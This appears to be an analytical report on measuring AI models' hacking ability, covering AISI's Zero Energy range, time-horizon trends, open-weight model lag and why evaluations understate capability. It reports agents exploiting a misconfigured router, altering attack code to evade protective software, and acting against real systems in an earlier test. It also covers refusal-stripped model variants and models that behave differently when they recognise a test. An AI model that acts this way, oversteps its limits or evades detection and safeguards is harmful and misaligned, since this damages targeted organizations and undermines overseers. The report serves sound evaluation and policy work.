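A model that succeeds in every run may still have a true success rate below 100%. When every run succeeds, the lower limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to n / (n + z²), where n is the number of runs and z is again 1.96. For 12 runs this is 12 / 15.84, or about 76%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 76% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the lower limit is 74%. The results therefore don't show that the newer model is more reliable, although it took a little over a third of the time and cost about two fifths as much.

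The interval also covers only repeated attempts on this one network. If Zero Energy has a weakness that suits these models, all twelve runs could have benefited from it. AISI has a sample of only one network for estimating how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on others of similar quality.

Many headlines led with a time of 5 hours and 18 minutes and a cost of $50. Those figures come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also objects to coverage that compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI took to build the network, since building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with people.

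Even a typical attack on a hardened network uses relatively few tokens. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt at the much easier Last Ones. Runs can also overlap. AISI must have run some of its twelve GPT-6.2 Astra attempts in parallel, because runs of this length would not fit one after another into the four days of testing, November 10 to 13. An attacker with enough money could likewise attack several networks at once.

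The two Astra models also worked in ways AISI had not seen before in its ranges. To get past the hardened services, they formed hypotheses about how the services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a working tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. One possible reason this behavior had not appeared earlier is that in a range with a planted route, an agent can get far by trying known techniques until one fits. AISI takes the results as support for OpenAI's rating of the models' hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework.

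AISI had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests on the first try.

### The setup error and other limits

The models had an advantage that AISI had not intended. A misconfigured router in the range let them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. AISI describes their position as assumed compromise, a term security testers use for tests that assume an intruder already has a foothold.

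Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. The later part of the attack is still evidence of their ability, because they had no login details and had to get from the exposed services to administrative control of the research section, past defenses that experts had reviewed. AISI's earlier ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start with access to the network, so the error makes Zero Energy roughly comparable to them. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same opening, in which case the error doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded where Sol failed.

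AISI had wanted to find out what would happen without the error, and the test didn't show that. The error did arguably make the test more realistic. Experts spent months on this network and still overlooked a faulty setting, and ordinary companies surely overlook more. An agent that notices and uses such a mistake is acting as a real intruder would. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model does well from the inside and fails from the outside, the obstacle is the first break-in.

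Other features of the test also made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The protective software worked automatically, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack. An agent that made a lot of noise could carry on for 15 hours.
- AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines.
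- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

It is less clear whether the network's size and makeup helped or hindered the agent. Zorz notes that the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organizations rely on cloud services to manage logins and much else. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company. A larger network would be harder for an agent to search without getting lost, but it would also offer more ways in, including staff the agent could deceive.

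Some of the test conditions held the models back. The models had no internet access, which AISI has restricted since agents in an earlier test used it to act against real systems (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI also expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the models' ability on this kind of network, but the results may overstate what the models could do to a company whose security team is watching, because a team that noticed the attack in its first hour might have ended it.

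### Testing on many networks

AISI keeps its ranges private and has published results on only three of them. A team at Fudan University tried to fill both gaps in June 2026. Their paper, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), introduced a set of ranges that anyone can download and run.

It has two parts. The first covers breaking in from the internet, using 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Some of these vulnerabilities were zero-days, some were already public, and the team planted others. The second covers what an intruder does after gaining a foothold, using eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Some of the networks have defenses, such as software that blocks suspicious programs, an operator who reacts to suspicious activity, or honeypots, which are decoy machines meant only to reveal intruders. The accompanying software resets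 the networks between runs and checks the machines for evidence that an attack succeeded, so an agent can't score by merely claiming success.

Every task has three levels of difficulty. For a web application, the agent gets only the address at the hardest level. At the middle level it also learns which pages have vulnerabilities, and at the easiest it also learns the type of each vulnerability. For a company network, the agent gets only the address of the entry point at the hardest level. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the easiest adds the known vulnerabilities and some hints.

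Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model combined with a scaffold, and gave them the same instructions and step limit. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did best on both parts.

| GPT-5.5 with Codex | Hardest level | With more hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Company networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

On the web applications, hints doubled the score, so the system had missed many vulnerabilities because it did not know where to look. Even with hints, it failed to exploit about two thirds of the vulnerabilities, so it faced other obstacles besides finding the right page. On the networks, hints raised the score by a bit less than half, and the system still failed more than half the tasks. This suggests that carrying out the attack was a large part of the problem even when the system knew much more about the network.

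The 31.7% and GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. A full solve on The Last Ones requires completing all 32 steps of one attack. The 31.7% is the share of tasks solved across eight networks, and Liu and colleagues describe even their best system as far from full compromise. However, eight networks give a better idea than one of how a model copes with unfamiliar surroundings.

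The failures fit what makes long attacks difficult. The systems overlooked hidden entry points, stopped partway through chains of steps, and gave different results when the same task was repeated. They also triggered honeypots and left traces that would have warned a defender. These last two weaknesses could hardly have shown up on AISI's ranges, because nobody was monitoring those networks. But some systems altered their attack code to get past the protective software, and some found vulnerabilities that the team had not known about, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI.

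Liu and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out whole attacks. That was a reasonable reading of the results for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has since released the two Astra models, and their record on Zero Energy makes it unwise to assume the conclusion still holds. Models may still be weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol.

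## How fast is the ability growing and spreading?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the much better defended Zero Energy in every run. Progress was fast, but these two results don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many times harder the second network is than the first. To measure a rate, evaluators need one scale that can measure both the weak models of a few years ago and today's strong ones.

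The scale used most is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs, so a model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes.

### From human timings to a horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking. The evaluator collects tasks of very different lengths, finds out how long human experts take on each, and records which ones each model completes. Peters combined four existing sets of tasks with a new one to cover a wide range of lengths, because the evaluator can't locate a model's limit if it solves every task or none.

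The evaluator then fits a logistic curve to each model's record. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of completing a task, and t is the time a human expert needs for it. The 50% horizon is h, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The base-2 logarithm log₂ t rises by one each time t doubles. A computer finds the values of h and b that best match the model's successes and failures.

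If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t = h and the part in the inner brackets is zero. Since exp(0) = 1, the chance of success is 1/2, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.693. With this b, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds are 1 to 1 at 60 minutes, 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general,

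80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. The multiplier is always below 1, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. How much shorter depends on b. If the curve were twice as steep, the same model would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

In this example, someone who quotes a horizon without its percentage can therefore be off by a factor of four. The choice of percentage matters less for the growth rate, because both horizons double equally fast as long as b stays about the same from one model to the next.

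### How fast the horizon doubles

To get a trend, evaluators plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/D)

D is the doubling time in months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that D was 8 for both the 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

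Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two of the best models of early 2026. It doubled about every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

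The differences between these estimates look small but add up quickly. In AISI's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 16-minute horizon, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The last column of the table shows how long a 16-minute horizon would become after one year at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 16 minutes after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 37 minutes |
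| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 45 minutes |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 69 minutes |
| Peters, mid-2025 | about 5 months | 84 minutes |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 94 minutes |

The gap is much wider after two years, when the horizon would be a little over two hours at a doubling time of 8 months and more than nine hours at 4.7 months. Models would handle tasks as long as a working day in just over three years by AISI's first estimate and just under two years by its second.

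Both answers were too slow. AISI's suite contains six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, so comparing the two somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress. But AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also well above its trend for the best models. It could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

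Later results make it less likely that the jump was isolated. The AI Security Institute describes the solving of Zero Energy as part of a rapid advance since April 2026. It hasn't calculated a new doubling time from that advance, and could hardly do so with its existing tasks.

### How far to trust the doubling times

The main problem is that the tasks are now too easy for the best models. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep scores low enough to measure. Without the cap, it can't calculate a time horizon for the newest models.

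Even with the cap, six long tasks are too few to show on their own that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon had reached eight hours. It succeeded on all six, but if they are a fair sample of tasks of that length, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 61% to 100%.

Data on how long the tasks take humans is also limited. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. Such estimates can be far off. For example, AISI has put the human time for The Last Ones at both 14 and 20 hours.

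An error of the same proportion on every task would not affect the doubling time. If every task took humans twice as long as estimated, for example, every model's horizon would be twice as long, but the growth rate would be the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the estimates are right for short tasks but twice the true time for the longest ones. The newest models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks, would then appear to have gained one more doubling than they had. At 4.7 months per doubling, horizons double 3.2 times in 15 months. Without the extra doubling, the true doubling time would be nearly 7 months.

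The estimates also depend on a small number of models, though this seems to be a lesser worry. When AISI recalculated its February figure leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also compared its figure with METR's results on software engineering, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Software engineering is broader than hacking but closely related to it, and METR uses its own tasks, so the rapid growth is unlikely to be an artifact of AISI's task suite.

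Horizons are much less comparable between studies than doubling times. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, recalls a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, while Lyptus found about three hours for models released eight months later. This difference would imply a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than the trend in either study, so it is more likely due to a difference in method. Peters had allowed only one attempt per task, for instance. The token budget also affects the result. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million, which is equivalent to ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

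Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly and easily complete others that take humans hours. To compare models over time without human timings, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from who solved which questions. On CAISI's scale, a model that is 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about 91%. This method requires no human experts, but its scores have no obvious meaning outside the tests, whereas a task length such as three hours is easy to understand.

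### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the best models are closed, which means their developers run them on their own computers and can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once the weights are public. How fast the ability spreads therefore depends heavily on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

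Evaluators usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

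The estimate of 4 to 7 months comes largely from one model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On single hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which puts it four months behind. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which puts it nearly seven months behind. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them. The difference still makes sense if open models learn individual skills sooner than they learn to complete a long attack. CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6.

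The next open model, Kimi K3, came within weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI on July 23 and updated it in August.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Full exploits (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 on average |
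| Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full solves of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

How far behind Kimi K3 looks depends on the benchmark. Its 17 steps on The Last Ones roughly match Opus 4.6's result with the same token limit, which suggests a lag of five months, and it finished the attack once, which Opus 4.6 never did. Its 32% on ExploitBench is all partial credit, because it never developed an exploit far enough to run its own code. With 0 successes in 41 tasks, its true success rate could be at most about 9%. Kimi K3 therefore gave companies with weakly defended networks much more reason to worry than the makers of a well-defended browser.

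CAISI's overall ability score for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 7 months on its index of hacking ability (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on the index was then GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Lyptus had found a lag of 5.7 months earlier in the year.

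Open models seem to be closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, although the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of four months as of May 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking, where it matched a model from February 2026, than in overall ability, where it matched one from December 2025. Developers may also limit hacking ability on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights.

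Even if that weakened the model, it was still strong. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges with better security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its weights five months later, in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

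If open models stay a fixed number of months behind the frontier, faster progress widens the difference in ability between the best closed and open models, though open models still reach any given level after the same delay. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months and open models follow the same path L months behind, the frontier's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long as theirs. With a lag of six months, that is 1.7 times at a doubling time of 8 months and 2.4 times at 4.7 months.

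### What the lag means for restricted models

Restricting a model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps the ability from most attackers only until someone releases an equally good open model. Defenders can use the lag between the two models to find and repair flaws, which is why AISI describes it as preparation time. A software maker can release several rounds of repairs in ten months, but four months may not be enough for organizations that are slow to install them.

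*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting models like Mythos pointless. This was premature, because the best open model at the time was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was far weaker than Mythos Preview, and a month later Kimi K3 still could not build a full browser exploit. The restriction had therefore delayed wider access to Mythos-level ability. The argument is stronger now that an open model matches Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, because an attacker whom Anthropic would never have given access to Mythos 5 can download something comparable.

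Restrictions can also shut out defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The paper recommends open-weight models as one way to prepare for such a loss, since no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines. But if defenders had to fall back on open models while a hostile state still had access to the frontier, their tools would be several months older than the attacker's.

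Open models may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro was less capable than GLM-5.2, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help most on tasks that the weaker model solves occasionally, and don't help on tasks it cannot solve.

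A model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. According to a report from October 29, 2026, which Epoch AI lists among its work on open models, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 was then 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

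If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy would arrive in the first half of 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of models and assumes that developers keep publishing their strongest weights.

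## Why can tests understate what a model can do?

A failed hacking test is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success, because something about the test may have kept the agent from using a skill the model has.

How much an evaluator can learn from a failure depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking that the model is as likely to have the skill as to lack it. A model without the skill always fails, and a model with the skill fails with probability f. After one failure, the chance that the model has the skill is

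f / (1 + f)

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have a skill, and a model without the skill would always fail the test. If a model with the skill would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate to 9%. If a model with the skill would fail 90% of the time, perhaps because the token budget is far too small, a failure lowers the estimate only to 47%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it.

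The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do, and it can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

### Token budgets

A capable model can fail a test because the evaluator stops it too early. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different token budgets. Performance rose log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. An attacker can get this improvement by raising the spending limit, which takes no technical skill.

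Log-linear growth also makes each further gain more expensive. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a gain of roughly six steps. If every further tenfold increase added six more, the model would need around 50 billion tokens to finish, which would cost about $40,000 at AISI's estimate of $85 per 100 million. This extrapolation is crude and probably optimistic, because the later steps seem to be harder. Mythos Preview finished the same attack with no more than 100 million tokens. A larger budget can reveal ability that a test with a smaller one would miss, but using a better model can improve results much more.

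Later work by AISI researchers qualifies the finding that scores did not plateau. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted a model as leveling off if its score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 CTF tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On the range The Last Ones, two of five models had leveled off by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably leveled off because the range was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps.

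Extra tokens help more with some kinds of work than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large token budget added only 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can use them to search, revise and check its work. Hacking tasks usually allow this, because an agent can try an exploit and see whether it works.

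Small token budgets now make tests understate a model's ability more than they used to. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models soon got stuck, and giving them more tokens mostly increased the cost. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. In AISI's experiment, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

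A fixed token cap understates ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges but only 2.5 million per task for its trend lines. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so under the lower cap every model would have appeared unable to finish it.

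AISI keeps the low token cap partly so that new results remain comparable with old ones, but the cap also flattens the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes a person only 12 hours. It is clearer that a cap that was generous for 2024 models makes 2026 models look closer to their predecessors than they are.

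### Scaffolds and tools

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave an early demonstration of how much tools matter. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Meta concluded that language models did poorly and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defense in their present state. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply immediately with the input that would break it. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that almost worked.

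Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run calculations and watch the program in a debugger. The model could make several separate attempts of up to 16 steps each, and the scaffold automatically checked whether each attempt had worked. The best score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, and on another from 0.24 to 0.76.

These comparisons set a single attempt against the best of up to 20, so the tools deserve only part of the credit. Glazunov and Brand's results for GPT-4 Turbo on the first group make it possible to separate the two effects:

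| GPT-4 Turbo | One attempt | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Tools helped much more than repeated attempts here. Some programs in the second group had an unintended flaw that was easy to trigger. With that flaw removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55, still well above the 0.32 it reached in 20 attempts without Naptime. Weaker models gained less. On the first group, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose only from 0.19 in 20 attempts without Naptime to 0.21 with it, probably because it could not reliably operate the tools.

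Today's evaluators all give agents some tools, but the choice of scaffold still matters. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Most of the team works for the security firm Alias Robotics, which also supplied the model and two of the scaffolds, CAI and GCAI.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved (of 33) | Cost per solved task |
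|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $341 |
| Codex | 15 | $114 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $97 |
| GCAI | 10 | $128 |
| CAI | 7 | $104 |

With the same model, the best scaffolds solved about twice as many tasks as the worst. Some of this gap may be luck, since each scaffold got only one run per task. CAI was also limited to $10 and 100 turns per run. The scaffolds did not all solve the same tasks. GCAI, a program of about 1,300 lines, solved two tasks on which both Claude Code and Codex ran out of time. When four scaffolds worked in parallel and shared what they found, they solved 19 tasks, though part of that gain would come from making four attempts, regardless of which scaffolds made them.

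Research on ordinary programming suggests that the scaffold's effect on scores is often smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, though token use per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a slightly larger difference, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Evaluators can't know in advance how large the effect will be, so *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the model itself.

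### Refusals

A model that declines a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as customers receive them, with safeguards on. For each of 430 vulnerable programs, it asked the model to explain a flaw, demonstrate that the flaw was real and build an exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every demonstration and every exploit, so they scored zero on all the tasks the study classed as risky. The three open-weight models succeeded on 59% to 64% of those tasks.

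GPT-6 Astra was one of the five models that scored zero, although it had built a full exploit for every flaw in ExploitBench and broken into Zero Energy. Saebo and colleagues set out to measure how models handle risky requests, and the zero is correct for that purpose. As a measure of hacking skill, it is a *false negative*, a result that wrongly indicates the ability is absent, and it would rank GPT-6 Astra below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model.

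Filters that providers run around the closed models, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of those models' refusals. Some filters acted late. In 12 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent produced a working demonstration or exploit before the run ended in a refusal.

Evaluators therefore ask for versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI says developers often supply these for its national security tests. Outside researchers with only a customer account usually can't get them, so they may badly underestimate the best closed models.

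A refusal can also look like a lack of skill unless someone reads the transcripts. In tests for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a CTF task without acting on it. Meta calls these responses "soft refusals" and thinks they may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hardest Cybench tasks.

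But removing refusals does not always raise scores. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) compared two open-weight models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less. Only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain, from 22 to 36 of 120 CyberGym tasks, and they found no link in the excerpts they examined between the extra successes and refusals by the original model. One of the two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had few refusals to remove, since it had refused only five times in 1,290 runs in Saebo and colleagues' study.

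### Retraining open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to weaken its refusals or make it better at hacking, so a test of the released version measures only what the model can do before that training.

Meta acknowledges two limits in its tests of Code World Model, its open-weight model for programming. The model solved 10 of 40 Cybench tasks, with ten attempts at each, and Meta judged that it was no more capable than other open models and that releasing it would not meaningfully increase the risk. Meta did not test what retraining could do because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it acknowledges that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious retraining. It also acknowledges that giving the agent only basic tools "may underestimate capabilities".

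The assumption about users is doubtful, because only one person needs the expertise to alter a model and share it. Zabihi and Pelaseyed got both of their altered models from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Someone who knows nothing about training can download such a version as easily as the original. Their results suggest that many altered versions are no better at hacking, but those versions were advertised as refusing less, which is a different aim from teaching the model new skills.

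Comparing the model with others, as Meta did, partly helps. If a poor scaffold lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking may still be right. But the comparison can't show whether one model would gain more than another from retraining.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve an AI agent on a small budget. They used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. The basic agent solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing, and no help from people or stronger models, they raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 80%.

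Most of that gain did not require retraining. The most effective method on this budget was having the model revise its own instructions after each failure and try again. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues retrained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it did better on tasks it had not seen. Training it for longer made its solutions less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts. These results come from easy tasks and an older model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models. But a developer who tests only the released version, in one scaffold, cannot tell how large the gain would be.

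*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on what others will get out of the model, and that the developer should publish it as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. It also calls for elicitation testing before a developer releases open weights, since the developer has no control over them afterwards.

### Broken tasks and other limits of the test

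Sometimes a task is impossible because the evaluator's software does not work. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 tasks in their benchmark because they were unsolvable. With those tasks included, a perfect agent would have scored 90%. Zabihi and Pelaseyed dropped one of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench because its test environment was faulty. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used only the 33 of Cybench's 40 tasks that passed their checks. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on 35, so at least two of the seven excluded tasks can probably be made to work. Such faults matter little when models solve a quarter of a benchmark, but they can make a nearly perfect model look as if it has reached its limit.

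Testing a model early can also understate what it can do. Developers often give evaluators a version that is still in training, and the released version may be stronger. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, for example, did better than an earlier one on both of AISI's cyber ranges.

A test can also be too easy to show where a strong model would begin to fail, as AISI's suite of single hacking tasks was for Mythos Preview. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling," and that applies even more to a suite like this one.

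Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so developers now check for this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so before relying on its results.

### What can attackers afford?

An evaluator could try to close all these gaps by giving a model an enormous budget, several specialized scaffolds and weeks of expert attention. One could object that this would measure what a very rare attacker could do, since few criminals can match the resources of a leading AI company. A developer who plans for the most extreme case may then restrict a model that ordinary attackers could never use so well.

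High token budgets are expensive mainly for evaluators, who need many tasks and several attempts at each. In its experiment with Irregular, AISI spent about $10 on an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 on the most expensive run. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,500 per model. An attacker with a single target pays only for the attempts on that target.

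The reply is stronger when elicitation takes rare skill or a lot of computing power. OpenAI's experts, for instance, gave GPT-6 Astra up to 64 helper agents and let it work on a browser for more than a day. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, so that readers can see what both a well-funded group and people with little money might achieve.

Irregular has proposed a measure that brings the cost of failed attempts into the result:

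cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

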